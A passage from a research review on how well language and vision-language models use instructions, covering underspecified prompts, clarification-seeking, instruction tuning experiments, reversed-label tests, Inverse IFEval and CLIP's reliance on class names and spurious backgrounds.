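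Five models answered without reasoning through intermediate steps first, and each got less than a third of that benefit. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B got all of it. Adding to the prompt that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong cut the Bayesian predictor's gain to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched that gain with reasoning but gained only about 1 without it. The models had the same information either way, so the shortfall came from how they used it. Ordinary instructions are harder to weigh because they rarely indicate how exact or reliable they are.

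### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

In these experiments, the description left out at most one or two facts. Developers who build a product on a language model may care about dozens of properties of its output but mention only some of them. For example, a prompt for a travel adviser might set the tone and forbid bookings but not mention visas.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini on three tasks: writing travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task. Each main prompt stated only 10 of them, but scripts and language models checked the outputs against all 20.

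In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement in more than 98% of its outputs even though the prompt omitted it. This happened most often with format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, and much less often with requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning about the weather. These percentages depend on which requirements were tested. Some came from prompts that developers had already published, and for those the rate was 65.2%, which suggests that developers often specify things a model would do anyway.

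The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which outputs met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts that omitted it as across prompts that stated it. The prompts differed in which other requirements they included, so adding or removing one instruction could change behaviour it did not mention.

Updates to the model had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the rate at which outputs met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements omitted from the prompt, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt did not ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A developer who had tested the same prompt only on the May version would not have known about this drop.

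Stating every requirement can also make models follow them less reliably. The models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained only one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but many of those the models met less often had no obvious conflict with the others. Yang and colleagues got better results by automatically searching for the requirements worth stating, which raised Llama's average score by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

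More recent systems still fill gaps in a prompt without mentioning them. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. Of 176 questions with something missing, 45% lacked a limit on scope (such as a time period or place), 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

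Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, for example by changing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". They tested three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, and scored the reports against the original questions. Missing scope and vague terms lowered the scores substantially, while missing preferences usually mattered less. The citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so a user could get a well-sourced report that answered a different question from the one they meant.

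Most often, the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they noticed, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those without one. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the gap mainly in the hardest cases, so this result does not show that stating assumptions lowers quality.

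### Asking the user

A model can also ask users for details missing from their prompts. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared this with having people write their own prompts. The 388 participants had preferences that a model could not know in advance: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or labelling examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

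Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than user-written prompts in every setting, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. Open-ended questions and invented test cases had more mixed results. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so.

Questions can help because people may not know their own rule until they see a case that tests it. In the email task, one participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions on this task were slightly worse with written prompts than with no information from the user, although Li and colleagues caution that this could be noise.

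In that study, the researchers told GPT-4 to ask questions. Models rarely do so on their own. Su and Cardie (2026) found this in *Knowing but Not Showing*, which tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they just gave the models the questions, the models almost always answered, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. But many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they recognized ambiguity less well than the 60–80% suggests.

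Missing information can be harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, but nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. The model can fill in the missing fact and answer confidently.

Asking more often only helps if the questions are good. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with a simulated user who could answer questions. In runs where the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification 38% of the time, and Google's Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. Too little clarification was more common in failed runs, so poor questions may have caused some of the failures.

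A model that asks for clarification also has to use the answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a detector that used a model's internal activity to decide when the model should ask for more information. The detector led to almost as many successful answers as perfect knowledge of when to ask would have. Yet across four models, it did not reliably beat letting the model answer as usual. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to how models use clarifications.

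Training may help a model ask better clarifying questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with complete task descriptions, removes some details and rewrites the rest as a natural request. A model then asks a simulated user questions and gets more reward for recovering more useful details. The skill carried over to human users. This method needs a complete description of each training task, so someone must already have written down the details a typical user leaves out.

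## Instruction tuning and whether models use what instructions say

Si and colleagues found that instructions had almost no effect on davinci but clearly affected text-davinci-002, which had been instruction-tuned. This suggests that instruction tuning teaches models to use the content of instructions. However, several early studies found that instruction tuning could raise scores without teaching models to do this.

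### How instruction tuning works

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on many tasks rewritten in one format. Each training record contains an instruction, an input and the correct answer, and often one or two worked examples. One record might combine "Write a short title for this document" with a news article and its headline, and the next might contain a review and an instruction to say whether it is favourable.

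The model receives everything up to the answer and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ over t of log p(y_t | instruction, examples, input, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where y_t is token number t of the correct answer. The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The sum usually covers only the answer, so the model does not have to learn to predict the instruction. Nor does the loss contain a separate reward for using the instruction, so a model can ignore it whenever the input and the worked examples are enough to work out the answer.

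To test whether instruction tuning carries over to new tasks, researchers hold out whole types of task, not just some of the examples. If a model has trained on ten sentiment datasets, testing it on an eleventh shows little about whether it can follow an unfamiliar instruction, because it may recognize the task. For a stricter test, researchers remove every sentiment dataset from training and then give the model a sentiment instruction.

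### From ZEST to InstructGPT

*Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller et al., 2020) tests models on task descriptions absent from their training data. In its dataset, ZEST, each description is a question that applies to many passages, such as one a visitor might ask about any national park. T5, one of the strongest language models of the time, scored 12%.

Natural Instructions (2021) collected 61 tasks and the instructions that crowdworkers received when they created the data. Models trained with these instructions did 19% better on unseen tasks than models trained without them. The successor, Super-NaturalInstructions (2022), expanded the collection to more than 1,600 tasks and used it to train a model called Tk-Instruct.

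Instruction tuning also worked at larger scale in two other systems. Google's FLAN (2021), with 137 billion parameters and about 60 training datasets, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. T0 (2021), with only 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on instructions from its customers and contractors instead of academic datasets. The training also used example answers written by people and human rankings of the model's own outputs. People preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. InstructGPT was meant to handle new requests of any kind, so its training had no sharp boundaries between tasks.

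### Misleading prompts

A good score on new tasks does not by itself show that a system understands its instructions. Dan, Zhou and Roth (2021) examined two leading systems that followed instructions for moving blocks in *Generalization in Instruction Following Systems*. Both did decently on the standard test but were extremely brittle when checked on things an instruction follower should be able to handle.

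If a model's success depends on its instructions, bad instructions should make it do worse. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. T0's designers had kept all datasets and prompts for this task out of its training. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates to combine with the two texts. Some used the right question, such as whether the first text justifies the second. Moderately misleading templates used a related question, such as whether the second text paraphrases the first, and extremely misleading ones used an unrelated question, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates added a remark on another subject, such as boiling bonito flakes for too long, and null templates added no words.

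Each model learned from 4 to 256 labelled pairs in one of these templates. GPT-3 received its examples in the prompt, while the others were fine-tuned on theirs. Every model, including GPT-3, learned just as fast with irrelevant text as with a proper instruction. Models generally did much worse with null templates, so some text helped even when its meaning had nothing to do with the task. Each model did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one of the two misleading kinds, but the more harmful kind varied by model. T0 did worse with questions like the one about sports news, whereas ALBERT, a much smaller model, did worse with questions like the one about paraphrase. Changing the answer words from "yes" and "no" affected the models far more than changing what the template asked.

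The labelled pairs may explain part of this. A person who saw "Is this sports news?" above 32 pairs whose answers plainly depended on inference would soon trust the answers over the question. Webson and Pavlick therefore also tested models without examples. Most of them, including GPT-3, did only slightly better than chance; the exceptions were in the T0 family. A 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones. T0++, the variant tuned on the most datasets, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the kinds of template, but it still did surprisingly well with some absurd ones.

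### Stripped and shortened definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during training as well as at test time. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions to make a small version of Tk-Instruct. In one condition, they cut the definition of each classification task down to its list of allowed labels and removed the definitions of all other tasks. On unseen tasks, this model scored almost as well as one trained and tested with full definitions.

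In another condition, the definitions stayed intact but the worked example had a wrong answer in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training records per task, and correct examples were only slightly better with 200. Wrong examples at test time did lower scores, mostly on tasks that ask for an analogy.

To see where the gains from instruction tuning came from, Kung and Peng compared an instruction-tuned T5 with a baseline that picks one of the allowed labels at random. On classification tasks, the baseline got 42.6% of the answers exactly right. The untuned T5 got only 12.8%, largely because just 27% of its answers were allowed labels. Tuning on one record per task raised that share to 97% and accuracy to 43%, so about 30 points of the improvement could have come from learning the form of the answer. With 200 records per task, accuracy reached 52%, and the additional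 nine points required more than guessing among the allowed labels.

The result was weaker for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. When Kung and Peng gave it stripped definitions at test time, it lost 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 on tasks that require free text, so it was evidently using the definitions for the free-text tasks.

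Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, studied which parts of a task definition matter. They used the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks, and set aside 76 of the training tasks for these experiments. They sorted the content of each definition into eight categories, such as the main description of the input, further details about the output, and the meaning of each label. They then deleted one category from all the definitions, retrained the model, and tested it on unseen tasks whose definitions had the same deletion. The table gives some of the results for two sizes of T5. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the output matches the reference answer.

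| Definition | T5-Large (770 million), classification | T5-XL (3 billion), classification | T5-XL, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.2 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Complete, but with the words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Without secondary details | 62.0 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Without any description of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without any information about labels | 55.1 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
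| Short form giving category, type of reasoning, domain and labels | 59.3 | 73.4 | 39.2 |

Random guessing scores 53.4, so T5-XL did little better than chance on classification when the definition was missing or contained nothing about the labels. A shuffled definition, which a person would have struggled to read, kept more than half of the benefit of a complete one on classification but only about a quarter on free text. On classification, T5-XL did better with the short form than with full sentences, and T5-Large did almost as well. The short form didn't explain the labels, but the category and domain may have identified the task well enough.

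These results fit Kung and Peng's finding that much of the benefit of instructions comes from the list of labels, but they also show that models used what the labels meant. When Yin and colleagues removed only the sentences that define the labels, T5-Large lost 2.8 points on classification and T5-XL lost 9.5. The loss was larger for tasks with labels that had already occurred in training, because familiar labels such as "yes" and "no" mean different things in different tasks and so need defining more. The list of labels helped only when the labels were new.

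Yin and colleagues also used a program to shorten the definitions by removing phrases whenever this did not lower the model's score. It removed about 60% of the text, and T5-XL's score rose by about 3 points. Some of that rise may come from the selection itself, since the program chose deletions by their effect on the score, but the models clearly did not need most of the text.

### What a fair test requires

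In both sets of experiments with definitions, the prompts usually contained two worked examples. Much of a definition may have repeated what the examples already showed, so even a good reader could have skipped those parts. Natural language inference has a similar problem, because a model given two texts and a space for "yes" or "no" has a fair chance of guessing the task from the inputs alone. So if a model's score stays the same when the instruction changes, the model may be unable to use instructions, or it may just not have needed this one.

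Tamkin and colleagues objected that Webson and Pavlick's work used established tasks without real ambiguity and did not cover newer models trained on human feedback. On AmbiBench, where only the instruction showed which of two features mattered, the best of those newer models came close to human accuracy.

Another kind of test gives the model an instruction that contradicts its usual behavior. Following the instruction and ignoring it then lead to different answers, so a correct answer is hard to explain unless the model used the instruction.

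### Reversed labels

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) changed the words a model had to use as labels. A typical instruction was to output one word for a positive film review and another for a negative one. The words could be natural ("positive" for a positive review), neutral ("foo" or "lake") or reversed ("negative" for a positive review). The experiment used nine two-class datasets, with twelve pairs of label words per dataset and no worked examples.

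Small models did worse with neutral words than with natural ones, but text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did almost equally well with both. Reversed words were harder. Averaged over the three reversed pairs, ChatGPT's accuracy was 11.8 points lower than with natural words, and GPT-4's was 15.7 points lower. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had trained mainly on standard academic tasks, scored below chance, and larger versions of OPT-IML did worse than smaller ones. In such training data "positive" nearly always means positive, so the tuning may have strengthened the models' habit of reading these words in their usual sense.

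The hardest reversed pair in each dataset swapped the dataset's own label names. With these labels, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were on average about as accurate as random guessing, though they were not guessing. On one dataset of film reviews, GPT-4 lost 5 points and ChatGPT gained 1, so both could follow an instruction to call a good review "negative". On SICK, an inference dataset, ChatGPT lost 96 points and GPT-4 lost 99, whereas guessing would have lowered their accuracy by about 50. To get almost every answer wrong, a model has to judge the sentences correctly and then use the ordinary label instead of the swapped one.

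The same models therefore followed a reversed instruction on one task and ignored it on another. Li and colleagues suspect that the reversal is harder to maintain on inference because that task takes more reasoning. Asking the models to think step by step helped a good deal with inference but not with sentiment. Even with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 was 24.3 points less accurate on the swapped names than on the natural ones.

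Newer small models also have trouble when worked examples, not instructions, reverse the labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with swapped labels. On two sets of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the swapped labels about 52% of the time. It had been right more than 90% of the time with ordinary examples, so the swap disrupted its answers without teaching it the new rule. The instruction above the examples still asked for the sentiment in the usual way, however, and the prompt contradicted itself. Part of the failure may be a compromise between conflicting evidence. (The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, adds nothing. It counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible when the two always differ.)

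Further training can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, connected each of two Llama chat models to an image encoder and fine-tuned them on questions about pictures. They then ran Li and colleagues' text-only test. Scores fell markedly after training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a common dataset whose questions do not specify the answer's format.

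Shiono and colleagues made two datasets of 5,000 questions each to test whether that omission mattered. Models trained with explicit format instructions later followed instructions more accurately than models trained without them, even though 17 of the training answers in a check of 100 records broke the required format. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the decline because it penalizes extra words. A reply such as "the movie review is positive" gets only 0.4 out of 1 when the expected answer is "positive". Still, the loss would be expected to produce this pattern, because fine-tuning on data in which the format never depends on the instruction does not reward a model for continuing to use the instruction to choose the format.

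### Instructions that contradict training conventions

Current models have many habits besides how they interpret labels. They write comments in code, arrange advice in lists and try to answer questions correctly, because the people who wrote their training answers did. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require models to go against such habits. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without paragraphs or lists. Another contains ten easy questions, of which the model must get exactly five right. Others require code without comments, or three sentences with one, two and three typos. Language models grade the answers, and their grades agreed with human experts' in 98% of cases.

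OpenAI's o3 did best, at about 76% in both languages, and GPT-5 scored 74% in English and 76% in Chinese. Scores varied widely across models and types of instruction. Asked in English to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, Claude 4 Opus with reasoning succeeded 90% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 never did, though DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72% on code without comments. A low score on deliberate errors may therefore reflect how strongly a model's training favoured correct answers, rather than a general inability to follow odd instructions.

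Intermediate reasoning made a large difference, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues gave models a sentence about the mean of some numbers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the version without reasoning scored 40% and 43%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model reconsider the response its fine-tuning favours. However, the 2026 paper *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* describes a failure in which a reasoning model replaces an unusual premise with the familiar version of the problem and reasons from that.

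One of the eight question types gives the model a flawed problem, such as a multiple-choice question with no correct option, and tests whether it notices the flaw. These questions contain no instruction that contradicts a habit, but their scores still count towards the total. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 6% on them in English and at least 40% on every other type, so its total understates how well it follows unusual instructions.

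Scores had risen slightly by early 2026. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3% for its own Seed1.8, 78.9% for GPT-5 and 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results accompanying *Seed2.0*, also from ByteDance Seed, add 80.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3% for GPT-5.2. ByteDance helped create the benchmark, so its own models may have had an advantage. GPT-5's score in the model card is three to five points higher than in the original paper, so small differences between models mean little. But no model in these comparisons scored much above 80%, and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.

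### Which early criticisms still hold

The broadest criticism, that models succeed without using the meaning of their instructions, no longer holds in general. It rested mostly on small models and on tasks that a model could often work out from other clues. Results on the reversed film reviews already contradicted it in 2023. A model that ignored the meaning of its instructions would also fail most of Inverse IFEval, because most of the questions forbid the model's usual way of answering.

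When an instruction conflicts with a habit from training, models still follow the habit in a substantial minority of cases. How often this happens depends on the task, the habit and whether the model reasons before it answers. Zhang and colleagues concede that their instructions are not meant to be useful in themselves, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. Ordinary requests conflict with training less often, so the failure rate on the benchmark is not an estimate of how often models disregard users.

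Kung and Peng's warning about evaluation also still applies, because it concerns the scores more than the models. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the 11-billion-parameter versions of Tk-Instruct and T0 had scored 62.0 and 32.3, which looked like a large difference in ability. Kung and Peng found that about a third of T0's answers on classification tasks were not among the allowed labels. When they restricted its output to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, above the 47% that their own small Tk-Instruct reached under the same restriction.

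Newer benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. IFEval, a widely used test of ordinary instructions, uses a program to check whether a model has met requirements such as a word limit. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on Inverse IFEval.

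## Class names and descriptions in vision-language models

An ordinary image classifier has one output for each class, and replacing the names "waterbird" and "landbird" with 0 and 1 would not change its answers. Vision-language models learn to relate images to text, so the class name affects their answers. For CLIP, one of the best-known such models, the class name is usually the whole description of the task.

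### How CLIP turns a name into a classifier

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. One encoder turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a second encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. CLIP measures how well an image and a caption match by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

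The training is contrastive: the model learns to distinguish matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. For a batch of N images and their N captions, it computes the similarity between every image and every caption, giving N² similarities. Training then adjusts both encoders so that each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. This doesn't require a predefined list of classes.

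To classify a new picture, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The text encoder turns these into embeddings t₁ and t₂, and the image encoder turns the picture x into an embedding v. A softmax, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to one, gives the answer:

p(class k | x) = exp(s × cos(v, t_k)) / Σ over j of exp(s × cos(v, t_j))

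The scale s is a number that CLIP learns during training, up to a maximum of 100. Here is an example with s = 100 and invented similarities:

| Picture | Similarity to "a photo of a waterbird" | Similarity to "a photo of a landbird" | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a lake | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| The same gull in a bamboo forest | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

For the gull on the lake, the difference of 0.02 becomes 2 after scaling, which gives a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Because the scale is so large, the bamboo can reverse the answer by lowering one similarity by only 0.03.

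This is zero-shot classification, since the user supplies no labelled examples. If the captions become "a photo of a lake" and "a photo of a forest", the same model classifies scenery instead of birds, with no change to its parameters or the picture's embedding. Changing two words is enough to separate the two tasks, which the labels in Waterbirds-100% could not do.

Radford and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why zero-shot CLIP did about as well on average as a classifier trained on CLIP's own image embeddings with four labelled examples per class. They pointed out that a picture contains many things, so a learner that sees only examples has to guess which of them the label refers to, whereas a caption names it.

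A class name can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for crane the bird and another for crane the machine, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" means a dog, though the text encoder may represent it as an athlete. Radford and colleagues therefore added context to the prompt, as in "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet".

### Captions or images as the source of robustness

CLIP drew attention because it stayed unusually accurate on new kinds of images. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second set of test photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's original test set, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also does better than earlier models on sketches, artworks and household objects photographed from odd angles.

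One explanation is that captions teach a model more about what matters in a picture than class labels do. Another is that CLIP's training images were more varied. The original paper mentioned both possibilities without separating them, and CLIP differed from earlier models in too many ways for a direct comparison to settle the question.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied the possible causes separately. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy one would expect from its ImageNet score:

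ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

The function β comes from a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. Without this correction, a model could look more robust just because it was more accurate overall.

Their first experiment changed the supervision but not the images. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so Fang and colleagues could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on these captions using CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the class labels. Both fell on about the same line, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP in effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's CLIP text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

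The second experiment used a more varied collection of nearly 15 million Flickr images and removed most of the language. A model first learned from the images alone, then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

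Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on a huge, varied collection that nobody has labelled consistently. The evidence is strong for the models they trained, but these were much weaker than OpenAI's. The model trained on the full Flickr text in the first experiment got only 31.5% on ImageNet. They could therefore have missed an effect of language that appears only at larger scale.

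Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed training images that closely resembled the test images and retrained CLIP. Its performance remained high overall, so the benefit of varied training data doesn't come only from near-copies of the test images. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, found that captions improved how well a model's features transferred to new classification tasks when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. Transfer is a different measure from effective robustness, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with findings about the latter.

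The wording of the prompt at test time seems to contribute little to robustness. In more than a hundred experiments, Fang and colleagues changed CLIP's class names and templates, sometimes putting random words around the name. The prompt could change accuracy substantially. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

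### Longer descriptions

If a class name leaves things out, an obvious remedy is to say more. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each class. A hen, for example, has a beak, two legs and feathers. They put each feature into a caption after the class name and scored the class by its average similarity:

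score(c, x) = (1/n) × Σ over d of cos(v, t_(c,d))

where d runs over the n descriptors of class c. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by a few percentage points, and a user could see which descriptors had contributed to an answer.

*Waffling Around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced descriptors such as beaks and feathers with random words and strings of characters, and the gains were comparable on a large number of tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from something other than the descriptors' meaning, probably from averaging several captions that all contained the class name. Radford and colleagues had already improved CLIP by averaging across 80 templates that didn't describe any particular class.

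The result resembles Webson and Pavlick's finding that language models learned just as fast with irrelevant text in the prompt as with a proper instruction. Some added words still help, though. Roth and colleagues found a language model more useful when they asked it for the broader category that a set of classes belonged to, which also helped with ambiguous names.

Extra text can also hurt in training. Fang and colleagues reached 50.5% accuracy on ImageNet when they trained on captions containing only a template and the class name, compared with 31.5% when they trained on the full Flickr text. This may be because the Flickr text doesn't always describe the image. For example, someone who posts a photograph of a payphone may write about their feelings towards telephones.

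CLIP's design also limits what a longer description can do. The image encoder processes the picture separately from the caption, so the caption cannot make the encoder focus on the bird. If the caption includes "ignore the background", CLIP encodes those words as part of the text embedding rather than following them as an instruction. It then compares the text embedding with the same image embedding it would use for any other caption.

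### What CLIP scores on Waterbirds

Zero-shot CLIP never trains on the Waterbirds images, so it cannot learn the dataset's artificial link between birds and backgrounds. But it may have learned the real-world link from the internet, where most pictures of ducks show water.

Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, report an average accuracy of 92.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 38.3%. These figures belong to a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name. A larger version, ViT-L/14, was no better, at 89.3% and 36.4%. Other papers give quite different numbers. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tested the ResNet-50 version, and *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested a CLIP model from OpenAI:

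| Source | Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molahasani and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 38.3% |
| Molahasani and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.3% | 36.4% |
| *Partition-Aware Unlearning* | CLIP ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| *Automated Background Swapping* | CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| *Perceptual Grouping* | OpenAI CLIP | 87.0% (plain mean of the groups) | 70.1% |

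The averages are hard to compare. Molahasani and colleagues also list the ResNet-50 model's accuracy on each group: 99.0%, 87.6%, 38.3% and 59.8%. Their unweighted mean is 71.2%. Weighting them by each group's share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did, gives 88% or 89%. Both figures are below the reported 92.8%, and Molahasani and colleagues do not state what weighting they used.

The group figures are more informative because worst-group accuracy combines reliance on the background with any general tendency to underuse one of the class names. The 59.8% is for waterbirds on water, so CLIP often failed to identify waterbirds even when the background favoured the right answer, perhaps because "waterbird" is a rare word and it is unclear which birds it covers. The 38.3% is probably for waterbirds on land, though the paper's notation is ambiguous. If so, the wrong background lowered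 accuracy by 21.5 points for waterbirds and 11.4 for landbirds. In *Perceptual Grouping*, the corresponding losses were 18.2 and 8.6 points. The background effects in the two papers would then be fairly similar, even though one worst-group score is nearly twice the other.

Molahasani and colleagues also had CLIP classify text-only descriptions of birds in various places. It was right for 100% and 96.8% of the descriptions in the two groups where bird and habitat matched, but for only 33.1% and 41.9% in the two where they didn't match. The association between waterbirds and water is therefore present in the text encoder as well, and clearer pictures of waterbirds would not remove it. Their remedy changes the embeddings, while other researchers change the training.

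### Associations that nobody asked for

Class names also bring in unintended features on ordinary photographs, not just on artificial datasets like Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found that the ResNet-50 version of CLIP relied on babies to recognize pacifiers. Its accuracy differed by 62.1 percentage points between photographs with and without a baby, and it tended to confuse pacifiers with water bottles. It similarly relied on cans to recognize can openers, with a difference of 45.2 points.

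Image search has the same problem, but it is harder to notice because no answer is strictly wrong. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the images that a model ranks highest for a word with the whole collection. In a search of face photographs for "person", smiling people were 12.3 percentage points more common among the top results of a model called AIMv2 than in the whole set, although every photograph showed a person and "person" does not imply smiling. Across the models tested, 14 of 15 such associations pointed in the same direction in a second set of faces, so they were not just specific to one collection.

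In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how recognition changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them into 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object. They judged how related an object was to a scene by using the internal weights of ten image classifiers to compare the object's class with that of the scene's original object.

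Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest pairs and the most distant. CLIP followed the same trend as models trained without text. But the decline depends on this measure of distance, because the curve had a different shape when they used distances between CLIP's text embeddings instead. The decline is also an average over scenes, and it came mainly from nature scenes. In some scenes with man-made surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

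### SpuriVerse

Newer vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, so they can read a whole question about a picture and not just compare the picture with a caption. To test such models on everyday photographs, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes the models already made:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors.
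2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
3. For each, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspect feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. If an umbrella had made the model answer "rainy" on a sunny day, for instance, both sets would show sunshine but only one would show umbrellas.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature than without it.

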